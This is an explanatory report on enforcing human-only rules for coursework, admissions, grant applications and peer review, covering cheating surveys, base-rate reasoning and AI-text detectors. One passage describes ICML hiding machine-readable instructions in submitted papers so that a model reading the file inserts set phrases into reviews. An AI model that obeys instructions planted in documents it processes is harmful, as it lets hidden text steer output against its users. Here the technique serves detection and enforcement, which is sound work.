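# Enforcing Human-Only Requirements When AI Assistance Is Undetectable

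## What a human-only rule demands and why people make one

A human-only requirement is a rule that a named person do a piece of work without help from artificial intelligence. Schools and universities set such rules for coursework and exams. Admissions offices, research funders, scientific conferences and companies that recruit volunteers for psychology studies have them too. The rules became urgent after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text by predicting likely next words) let anyone obtain a competent essay in seconds. The essay often carries no clear mark of who or what wrote it, so an institution enforcing its rule must look for evidence elsewhere or arrange the work so that enforcement requires less evidence.

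Few of these rules ban AI outright. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large British exam boards, lets students use a chatbot as a source for some coursework. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), students must name the tool, give the date and hand in a copy of the exchange, and they earn no marks for anything the tool did in their place. Passing the tool's work off as their own is malpractice. Under *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, allows applicants limited AI help with administrative burdens but rejects applications that AI has "substantially developed". In practice, the requirement covers whatever part of the work somebody needs a person to do, which depends on why they need it.

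### Four reasons for the rule

The most familiar reason for a human-only rule is to measure what a person can do. Employers and universities rely on grades for this, and specialists call the degree to which a result supports such a conclusion its validity. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from England's exam regulator, treats AI as a threat to validity because learners may submit material that does not reflect their own knowledge or skill. Ofqual accepts that some qualifications test skill with AI, and it warns exam boards against precautions that make assessments less accurate. For example, candidates without internet access may be unable to show the full range of their research skills.

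Other rules exist to make people learn. Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham, in *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*, describes coursework as hours of research, drafting and revision that build skills for later life. Is it true that AI help gets in the way of this? Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the idea on fractions. They gave one group of online volunteers a chatbot for a dozen problems, removed it without warning, and set three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had screened out weak participants by a method that let some through if the chatbot had answered for them. With the flaw repaired, a second experiment gave 71 against 77 per cent.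 Participants who had mostly asked for answers scored 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76, about the same as the people without AI. (They chose for themselves how to use the tool, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers did the damage.)

By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. If the rule's purpose is learning, there is decent evidence for banning ready-made answers but much less for banning explanations.

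Fair competition is a third reason. NIH acted because some investigators were submitting far more applications than it traditionally expected, possibly with AI's help, and straining the review system. Alongside its rule on AI-written applications, it set a cap of six applications per investigator per calendar year. Only 1.3 per cent of applicants exceeded that number in 2024. The cap is much easier to enforce than the rule, since NIH can count applications without deciding whether AI wrote them.

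Finally, some people want human work because it is human. Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants to researchers, forbids AI tools unless a study calls for them and requires that the data be "genuinely yours" (*Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*). *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes the promise of "100% human" responses as central to what draws researchers to such platforms. A psychologist studying how people reason gains nothing from a chatbot's answer, however good it is. Liu and colleagues recruited through Prolific and, for the final fraction problems, only asked participants not to use AI, so their result depends on people having honoured that request. Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's work, raises a similar concern, and NIH bars its reviewers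 from using AI for their critiques.

### How the purpose decides what counts as a breach

Suppose one student runs a finished essay through a grammar checker, another writes one from a chatbot's outline, and a third hands in a complete AI draft. Which of them has broken a human-only rule?

The California Institute of Technology's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* permits tools that review grammar and spelling but lists AI outlines and AI drafts as unethical, because the admissions office hopes to hear the applicant's own voice in the essays. JCQ's *Adjustments for candidates with disabilities and learning difficulties* is stricter about foreign-language exams, where candidates may not use spellcheckers or predictive text because examiners mark the accuracy of the language. The same reasoning applies to human help. A candidate who cannot write may dictate to a scribe, but in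 a foreign-language writing exam must spell out every word letter by letter. JCQ's general principle is that a scribe may not perform tasks that belong to the assessment objectives, and this principle also works well for software.

AI-generated outlines are a hard case because the harm depends on what the work is meant to show. An outline would do little harm in a test of written accuracy, but in a history essay it may replace much of the selecting and ordering of arguments that the examiner wants to see. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI research meeting, offered its 2026 reviewers a strict policy that banned LLM use and a permissive one that allowed some. According to leimao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, even the permissive policy let reviewers use a model only to polish their prose, not to suggest an outline or key points for a review. That makes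 sense if the conference wants reviewers' own judgement about which strengths and weaknesses matter.

A complete AI draft defeats all four purposes of a human-only rule. Only disclosure changes how the draft is treated. A British student who properly acknowledges AI text may avoid a malpractice charge but still gets no marks for that text.

Caltech suggests that applicants in doubt ask whether it would be ethical for a trusted adult to do the same task. A teacher may correct spelling but may not write the draft. The test is useful but less clear for outlines, because plenty of teachers help pupils plan an essay and nobody calls it cheating. It also does not help people who do not know that they are using AI. JCQ describes an art student who put source material through DeepL, a translation service, and said they had not realised it relied on AI. The student had signed a declaration that the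 work was their own, and the exam board awarded zero marks for the component.

### What enforcement needs

To enforce a human-only requirement, somebody must observe a breach, attribute it to a particular person, prove it to the institution's standard (for instance, that it is more likely than not), and impose a penalty. The requirement deters people who expect all of this to happen. Because each step can fail, the chance of a penalty is lower than the chance of completing any single step. If teachers notice half of all breaches and can prove two in five of those, one breach in five ends in a penalty (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), and making the penalty harsher does not raise that share.

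Most of the chain appears in a leaflet for British pupils, JCQ's *Information for candidates Non-examination assessments* (2026). It says that the work must be the candidate's own and that candidates will normally have to sign a statement, or attestation, confirming this. It warns them, "Don't think you won't be caught", and lists penalties from zero marks to a temporary bar from all subjects. Until a pupil signs, the school settles any suspicion itself. After that, it must report the case to the exam board, which can punish the false declaration as well as the borrowed text.

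ICML enforced its rules on LLM use in peer review. Its *LLM Policy* said that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own submissions rejected. The organisers then hid machine-readable instructions in the papers that would lead a model given the file to put particular phrases into the review, and people checked the flagged reviews by hand. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken rules that they had explicitly accepted. That count includes only the reviewers whom the check caught, so the total number who broke the rules could be higher.

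Universities seldom have evidence of that kind. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, admissions and vivas (oral examinations). When staff cannot observe the breach, the case depends on what the student says.

### When a check raises a flag

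Any check on finished work can miss a violation or flag an innocent person. Its sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written work that it flags. To work out how likely it is that a flagged student broke the rule, a teacher needs both of these numbers and the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that break the rule.

The table shows the results of an imaginary check on 10,000 essays. The check has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent in both columns, and only the base rate differs.

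| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that break the rule | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Essays that keep the rule | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 198 |
| All flagged essays | 980 | 278 |
| Share of flagged essays that broke the rule | 82% | 29% |

With a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the chance that a flagged student is innocent is 18 per cent in the left-hand column and 71 per cent in the right-hand column. These figures differ from the false positive rate because that rate is the share of honest essays that get flagged, not the share of flagged essays that are honest. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, the share of flagged essays that broke the rule is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When violations are rare, even a small fraction of the honest essays can outnumber the guilty ones.

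The base rate also depends on how an institution words its rule. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates reported by LBC, well over nine in ten had used AI to help with assessed work, but only 12 per cent had included AI-written text. A ban on all AI help would therefore make rule-breakers of far more of these students than a ban on AI-written text.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People call AI assistance undetectable in three different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

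If AI text is undetectable in the strict sense, it is statistically indistinguishable from human text, so a check that looks only at the words will flag AI work exactly as often as human work. When *s* = *f*, the formula gives *b*, so a flag gives the teacher no information. Better software cannot help, because the words contain no difference to detect, but information from outside the text still can. The statistician Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...*, describes watermarks, which are hidden patterns that an AI provider puts into its output and that someone with the right key can later recognise. They work only where the provider cooperates.

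More often there is a signal, but it is too weak to prove a breach. A teacher notices a sudden change of style, or a detector returns a high score. In the right-hand column of the table, a flag raises the probability of a breach from 1 per cent to 29 per cent, which justifies talking to the student but is a poor reason for punishment. Ofqual accordingly tells exam boards to treat detection tools as sources of evidence and never to decide a case on their results alone. JCQ notes that the tools give lower scores to AI text that a student has edited, and that their accuracy depends partly on the writer's command of English. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that some American universities have turned away from detectors.

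Sometimes AI use is undetectable only because nobody was watching. If a student reads an AI-generated outline on a phone and puts it into their own words, the essay may show no trace of it, but a supervisor in the room could have seen the phone. According to *Universities and AI* (telescoper, 2026), an academic's blog post, a report by the Office for Students, which regulates England's universities, and the charity Advance HE concludes that AI makes it "close to impossible" to assess unsupervised coursework reliably. The report suggests a return to written exams and other supervised work. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes students' frustration that their institutions seemed unable to tell human work from AI work.

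Tewari writes that enforcing a rule on AI text depends on reliably detecting such text. That is true for an essay written at home, but an invigilator in an exam hall can enforce the rule without being able to recognize AI text, provided that the supervision covers the right things, such as internet access. JCQ describes a pupil who typed a religious studies exam in American spelling and strikingly sophisticated language. The pupil denied using AI, but the exam board found against them and removed the marks. It later emerged that the school had failed to disable internet access on the word processor.

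### Contract cheating, the older problem

Long before chatbots, students could pay someone else to write their essays. Clarke and Lancaster (2006), in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*, named this contract cheating and defined it as submitting, for academic credit, work that students have paid contractors to write. Later researchers widened the term to cover unpaid help from friends and relatives. Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, quotes a definition that depends on whether the third party's contribution leaves "reasonable doubt as to whose work the assessment represents". This definition needs little change to cover chatbots.

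Ghostwritten essays and AI drafts are also similarly hard to detect. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match existing sources. A ghostwritten essay can pass because it is new text, and an AI draft can pass for the same reason. Newton notes that sellers of ghostwritten essays advertise them as "plagiarism-free". Ghostwritten essays are in one respect harder to detect, since even a perfect detector of AI text would not flag an essay written by a human.

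In another respect, students who hired ghostwriters were easier to catch than those who use chatbots. A student using a chatbot needs no accomplice and may pay nothing, whereas one hiring a ghostwriter has to find one and usually pays, and the ghostwriter knows what happened. Clarke and Lancaster found cheating by monitoring RentACoder, a website where customers invited programmers to bid for work, rather than by reading essays. They identified 12.3 per cent of the requests as contract cheating and traced these to 236 users, only 8.1 per cent of whom had made just one request. Even so, Newton found no reliable objective measure of how many students took part in contract cheating, and most of what researchers know comes from asking students.

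## How many people break the rules, and how that is measured

Students have little to gain by telling a researcher that they cheated. At Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam, those caught cheating fail the course the first time and face expulsion if they do it again, and staff remind everyone of these penalties each semester. For *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (2024), Nguyen and Goto directly asked 457 of the university's undergraduates in May 2023 whether they had cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and 9.6 per cent said yes. An indirect question to other students at the same university produced an estimate of 23.7 per cent.

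Direct questions undercount cheating for reasons besides fear of punishment. Most surveys of cheating rely on volunteers, and people who have cheated may not volunteer. Newton's 2018 review of surveys on paid contract cheating covered 71 samples. The median response rate was 17 per cent where Newton could establish one, and in more than half of the samples the researchers did not report promising students anonymity. Some students also break a rule without realising it, so they would say they had not cheated even in a perfectly private survey.

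### The list experiment

Nguyen and Goto asked the question indirectly, using a list experiment. They showed the 457 students four harmless statements, such as having once received the top mark in a subject or intending to take summer courses. Another 467 students saw the same four statements and a fifth, that they had cheated with ChatGPT. Everyone reported only how many statements applied to them, so an answer of "two" did not reveal which two.

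Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between the group means must then come from the fifth statement:

estimate = treatment mean − control mean = 2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237

So about 23.7 per cent had cheated. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move an estimate, depends on the spread of answers in each group (*s*) and the number of people in it (*n*):

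standard error = √(*s*ₜ²/*n*ₜ + *s*꜀²/*n*꜀)

The standard error here is 6.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 10 to 37 per cent.

That is a lot of uncertainty for a survey of 924 people. Most of it comes from the harmless statements, because students differ in how many apply to them and the researchers cannot subtract this variation for each student. If everybody answered honestly, asking the same 924 students directly would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. A list experiment would need more than 20,000 students to match that.

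Estimates for subgroups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimated that about 33 per cent of women in the later years of their degrees had cheated, and that the rate for women in the first two years was 43 percentage points lower, or about minus 10 per cent. Nguyen and Goto sensibly treat the negative figure as no evidence of cheating, but it is also a reason to be wary of their advice that universities watch particular groups of students more closely.

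A list experiment also depends on people counting correctly and feeling safe. A student to whom every statement applies reveals the sensitive behaviour by reporting the maximum. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, dealt with this by using six harmless statements and merging the answers "0" and "7" into one option for the group that saw the sensitive statement. Counting errors were harder to fix. In a pilot, Newton tested participants' attention with five absurd statements and one true one, "I am a living human being". Many answered "5" instead of "1", apparently because they gave the true statement's position on the list rather than the count. Newton reworded the instructions and excluded the pilot answers from the cheating estimate.

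### Randomised response

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) explains that each respondent uses a randomising device and keeps the result private. The result determines whether they answer the sensitive question or give an automatic reply.

Suppose that students roll a die before answering whether they have cheated. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes no longer incriminates anybody, because it may have come from the die. But the researcher knows how often the die forces a yes. If *q* is the chance of a forced yes, *p* the chance of a truthful answer and π the share of students who have cheated, then the share who say yes is

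λ = *q* + *p*π, and therefore π = (λ − *q*) / *p*

With this die, *q* is 1/6 and *p* is 2/3. If 30 per cent of students say yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20 per cent.

In *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025) used a randomised response technique to measure unauthorised AI use in examinations among 498 students at a large European university. For a sample of that size, the standard error in the die example would be √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) / *p*, or 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a direct question answered honestly. This loss of precision is much smaller than in a list experiment.

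The weakness is that an innocent student who rolls a one has to say yes to a question about cheating, and some will say no despite the instructions. If one in five of the innocent students who rolled a one did so, the estimate in the example would fall from 20 to 16 per cent, and the researcher could not tell why.

### Bayesian truth serum

Privacy makes an honest answer safer but gives nobody a reason to provide one. Bayesian truth serum, devised by the economist Drazen Prelec, adds a reward. Respondents answer the sensitive question and also predict how other people will answer it. They then score points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For an answer given by a share *x* of respondents, when the average prediction was *y*, the score is ln(*x*/*y*). (The average is a geometric mean, and a separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

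This favours the truth because people tend to treat their own behaviour as evidence about everybody else's. A student who has bought an essay probably thinks that buying essays is more common than other students suppose, and so expects "yes" to beat the group's prediction, while a student who has never bought one expects "no" to do better. Each does best by telling the truth, provided that the others do the same. Probably few respondents work this out for themselves, so in practice they have to take the researchers' word that honesty is their best strategy.

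Curtis, McNeill and colleagues used the method with 4,098 Australian students in *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating* (2021). According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021), the researchers gave a dollar to charity for each participant and told half the participants that truthful answers would increase the donation.

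Some people will lie even with a reward, so researchers combine the admissions with respondents' guesses about what share of their peers have cheated and what share of those cheats would admit it. Suppose 5 per cent of students admit to buying an essay, and students guess, on average, that 10 per cent of their peers have done so and that 40 per cent of those would admit it. If the 40 per cent guess is right, the true share is 5 / 0.40, or 12.5 per cent. One way to combine the three estimates of 5, 10 and 12.5 per cent is to take their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is about 8.5 per cent.

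This average is a compromise between three assumptions: that people confess honestly, that they know how much their peers cheat, and that they know how readily cheaters confess. Averaging helps if the errors are in different directions, but not much if students overestimate their peers' dishonesty. They would then guess too high on cheating and probably too low on confession, and both errors raise the result.

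### What the surveys say about contract cheating

Newton's 2018 review pooled the answers of 54,514 students, collected between 1978 and 2016. Overall, 3.5 per cent said they had paid somebody to do their work. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7 per cent, which Newton said could represent 31 million students worldwide.

The data show a rise, but it is easy to overstate. The year of the survey accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation between samples. Admissions of the most common kind of cheating in each study also rose, so students may have been cheating more in general, or may just have become more willing to admit it. Newton also points out that recent samples came more often from countries outside North America, and paid cheating may always have been more common in those countries. All the figures are probably too low, because the surveys relied on volunteers.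 Curtis and Clare, in *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating*, combined data on 1,378 students and also found a rate of 3.5 per cent, with samples ranging from 0.3 to 7.9 per cent. Of the students who had contract cheated, 62.5 per cent had done it more than once.

In the Australian survey, students promised a larger donation were 2.46 times as likely to admit to submitting ghostwritten work. Using the prevalence formulas, Curtis and colleagues estimated that 7.9 per cent of students bought and submitted such work and that 11.4 per cent obtained ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites. In earlier Australian surveys, the rate of commercial contract cheating was about 2 per cent.

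The incentive made little difference to admissions of file-sharing. According to Curtis, this is because students find file-sharing more acceptable and so have less to hide. This result supports the method, because an incentive to be honest should matter most where people are most tempted to lie. Still, only part of the 7.9 per cent comes from students' own confessions. If an ordinary question produces 2 per cent, multiplying by 2.46 gives about 5 per cent, and the rest comes from what students believe about one another.

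### What the surveys say about AI

A 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 95 per cent of full-time British undergraduates use AI, The Decoder reports. AI use often breaks no rule, so researchers estimating cheating have to ask specifically about use that does, and they rely on students to know what the rules forbid.

Newton surveyed British undergraduates in their second year or above through Prolific in August 2024. The list experiment compared 640 students whose list included a statement about using AI to cheat in the past 12 months with 616 whose list did not. It produced an estimate of 21.9 per cent for the academic year 2023/24, with a standard error of 6.48 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 35 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with anything from one student in eleven to one in three having cheated.

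When Newton asked directly, 8.9 per cent said that they had used AI to cheat. Some of the gap between this figure and the list experiment's estimate may come from the answers available rather than from lying, so the gap does not establish that more than half of the cheats lied. The direct question let students answer that they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating, and 9.4 per cent did so. The list experiment had no such option, so an unsure student had to count the statement as true or false. If all of these students had counted it as true, the list experiment would have given about 18 per cent without anyone lying. The Vietnamese comparison avoids this problem because both questions required a yes or no.

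Some of the students' descriptions show why they were unsure. One had a chatbot turn research notes into a first draft, rewrote it, and called this cheating. Another asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and said this was not cheating. Of the usable descriptions, 44 were about planning and ideas, and 29 were about having AI write the main content. Yet 85 per cent of the students surveyed agreed that they knew their university's rules.

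Newton's sample also had too few young students, with 24 per cent aged 20 or under compared with 52 per cent of the population. Adjusting for age raised the direct figure only slightly, to 9.2 per cent, so the age imbalance is a much smaller problem than the width of the interval.

Nguyen and Goto also asked students whether they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. The list experiment produced an estimate of 21.6 per cent, and 22.5 per cent said so when asked directly. Oddly, students who concealed past cheating were apparently quite open about planning more, perhaps because a university can punish cheating but can do little about an intention to cheat.

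By far the largest survey covered more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published it in *Science* in May 2026. According to Kapoor, in an article for Berkeley, at least 9 per cent of the students who used AI reported using it to cheat. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so that is roughly 6 per cent of all students surveyed. Of daily users, 26 per cent reported cheating with AI, compared with 7 per cent of monthly users. Chirikov does not know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

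The researchers used an indirect method, but Chirikov calls the results conservative because students still had to recognise that their use was forbidden. The wording of the question is another reason to expect an undercount. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026) notes that it concerned submitting AI-generated content as one's own, so a student who asked a chatbot for the answers to a multiple-choice test could truthfully say no. Only 5 per cent of biology students reported cheating, which may be because biology courses at large universities use many closed questions. The article also objects that the data were two years old on publication, and that AI systems had become much better at reasoning in the meantime. This is a good argument against using 9 per cent as an estimate for 2026, but it doesn't affect the estimate for 2024.

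### Measuring violations without asking anyone

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed essays from 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed an attestation that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023, the attestation also ruled out generative AI.

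The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted applicants with at least one essay that it classified as AI-written with high confidence. These made up 21.8 per cent of applicants in 2023, 45.1 per cent in 2024 and 56.1 per cent in 2025, so most of the 2025 applicants appear to have signed a false statement.

How far can a detector be trusted with a claim like that? The older applications provide a check. ChatGPT came out one day before the deadline for 2022, so hardly anybody in the first three cycles can have used it, and GPTZero flagged on average only 0.8 per cent of those applicants. Given the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*, the base rate can be recovered from the share of applicants flagged:

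*b* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If GPTZero detected every violation of this kind, the true figure for 2025 would be 55.7 per cent, barely different from the raw figure. If it detected 80 per cent, the true figure would be about 70 per cent. False alarms at this level hardly affect an estimate for the whole pool, though they can ruin a case against one applicant.

The check shows only how GPTZero classified human writing from before 2023, and people who read a lot of AI text may since have begun to write more like AI. GPTZero's category also includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, so the 56 per cent may not all have had a chatbot write the whole essay, though the attestation prohibited both uses.

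The admissions office did not use a detector and had no systematic procedure for finding or punishing violations. To test whether its staff could recognise AI-written essays anyway, Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, drawn equally from those that GPTZero had classified as human and as AI-written, and asked them to rate how likely each was to be AI. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen AI essay had a 70 per cent chance of being rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one (counting ties as half). Guessing would give 50 per cent. Of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero had classified 68 per cent as AI-written. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

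In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who used AI were also less likely to get in, by 7.7 percentage points for each AI-written essay. Because AI users may differ from other applicants, the researchers adjusted for nearly 400 characteristics, including grades, test scores, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. This reduced the gap to 1.5 points per essay, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.7. The typical AI user submitted 2.32 such essays, which makes the total gap about 3.5 points.

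Isley and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other differences between the applicants. This matters because the characteristics they could measure explained four-fifths of the original gap, and a few they could not measure might explain the rest. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 for the typical user, because AI-written essays tended to be better, which had hidden part of the effect. But using AI changes an essay's quality, so this comparison no longer captures the total effect of AI use. It is better read as a rough estimate of how much readers dislike AI writing when the essays are equally good.

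The staff experiment suggests whom this dislike affects. Officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers allowed for the essays' measured quality. Whether GPTZero had classified the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference once suspicion was taken into account. An honest applicant who happens to sound like a chatbot would presumably suffer too. (The officers may instead have become suspicious of essays that were weak in some way the quality measure missed.)

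### Why the estimates differ

The studies that produced the figures of 6, 22, 24 and 56 per cent differ in several ways at once, so the figures can't be compared directly. But some of the studies contain comparisons in which only one thing changes.

| What changes | Comparison | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Vietnamese undergraduates: direct question or list experiment | 9.6% or 23.7% |
| Date | Applicants to the master's programme: 2023 or 2025 | 21.8% or 56.1% |
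| Definition | Applicants in 2025: AI-written essays only, or also essays mixing human and AI text | 56.1% or 71.5% |
| Population | Applicants in 2025: domestic or international | 38.6% or 69.3% |
| Unit | AI-written essays in 2025: share of essays or share of applicants | 29.4% or 56.1% |

The date of measurement may matter most. Under the same rule, the share of applicants flagged rose by 34 percentage points in two years, more than the gap between the American and Vietnamese surveys. A figure from 2023 or 2024 is therefore probably too low for the same kind of work today. The wider definition in the table produces some false positives, since it also flagged about 4 per cent of applicants from before ChatGPT.

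The table omits stakes because none of these studies varied them while holding other factors constant. An applicant to a competitive programme has more to gain from a polished essay than a student has from one homework assignment, but may also have more to lose if caught. Chirikov suspects that pressure for perfect grades encourages cheating at selective universities, which is plausible, but a survey of only those universities cannot test it.

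Surveys usually report the share of people who cheated at least once in a year, but the base rate a teacher needs when judging a flagged essay is the share of essays that break the rule. If 22 per cent of students cheat, every student hands in ten pieces of work a year, and those who cheat use AI for two of them, then only 4.4 per cent of submissions break the rule. The imaginary check from the previous section had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. A teacher who used that check and took 22 per cent as the base rate would expect 8 per cent of flagged essays to be wrongly flagged, when the correct figure would be 35 per cent.

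## What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

The best commercial detectors miss less unedited chatbot text than that imaginary check does, and they wrongly flag fewer human-written essays. When someone has altered AI text to avoid detection, results range from excellent to almost useless, depending on the tool used to alter it and the version of the detector.

### From text to score

Most detectors are trained classifiers, which Tewari compares to spam filters in an article republished by The Scientist. A developer trains a model on a large set of texts labelled "human" or "AI" until it separates the two groups well. The model then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like the AI examples. Other detectors measure how predictable the words are, because AI text tends to use words that a language model rates as highly probable. According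 to Epoch AI, a research institute that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, GPTZero relies on this predictability and on how much it varies across the text.

Each company scores texts on its own scale, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that AI wrote the essay. The real probability also depends on the base rate, the share of essays written by AI, which the software does not have. To turn scores into verdicts, somebody has to choose a threshold and flag every text that reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through.

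Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this trade-off. They had four AI models write a counterpart to each of 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. The table gives the error rates of four detectors at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The miss rates are only for passages by Claude Opus 4.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged (0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9) | AI text missed (0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9) |
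|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% / 0% / 0% | 1.2% / 2.2% / 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% / 0.71% / 0.71% | 2.9% / 2.9% / 3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% / 0.11% / 0.11% | 29.9% / 37.3% / 42.4% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 97.7% / 95.0% / 89.9% | 0.2% / 0.6% / 2.1% |

Originality.ai shows the trade-off most clearly. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 removed more than half of the false positives but increased the share of AI text it missed from 30 to 42 per cent. GPTZero's figures hardly changed, so very few of its scores can have been between 0.1 and 0.9. The open-source classifier missed little AI text only because it flagged nearly everything.

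Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to match. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, Pangram was the only detector they tested that stayed within the limit without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

### How well detectors do on unaltered text

AI detectors differ so much that a bad result for a free one is weak evidence against the commercial ones. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that a detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, wrongly flagged 76.3 per cent of formal human writing. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors recognised every human text and others recognised none (The Decoder, *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify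 human writing*).

The leading detectors do very well on human writing. Epoch AI tested them on 495 passages of about 500 words, written by 99 established authors before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When Epoch AI had three 2026 models write passages from a simple request, no detector missed more than 2 out of 297. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts.

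GPTZero also flagged almost none of the admissions essays written before ChatGPT, which is perhaps more convincing evidence because applicants wrote them for real applications.

As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* texts could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. Pangram made no mistakes on 1,992 human passages, so its true error rate on human writing could still be as high as 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 150 of them.

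The error rate also varies with the kind of text. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that, in Pangram's own tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.02 per cent of English academic writing but 0.49 per cent of poetry. They warn that lists, instructions and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives, so a mathematics problem sheet is a bad candidate for checking. Short texts are harder too. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero missed far more AI text and Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the restaurant reviews.

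Detectors also become outdated when new AI models appear, because the examples they learned from predate those models. When Pangram announced its May 2026 update, it acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

### A theoretical limit on detection

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any possible detector can work, based on how closely AI text resembles human text. The paper measures the difference between them by total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest gap, across all possible collections of texts, between the chance that a piece of AI writing belongs to the collection and the chance that a piece of human writing does. It ranges from 0, when AI and human writing are statistically identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

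The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. AI text falls into it with probability *s*, the sensitivity, and human text with probability *f*, the false positive rate. The difference between them cannot exceed TV, so

*s* ≤ *f* + TV

The AUC, or AUROC, from the admissions experiment is the area under the curve that plots *s* against *f* as the threshold changes. Since *s* can exceed neither *f* + TV nor 1, adding up the area under that ceiling gives

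AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.1, the best possible detector can have an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it could catch at most 11 per cent of AI text.

The theorem is correct, but it does not specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would write more like people, and supported this with experiments on artificial data and on GPT-2, a 2019 model family, in which larger models came closer to human text. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, which companies train to answer questions in a particular way, not just to imitate human writing.

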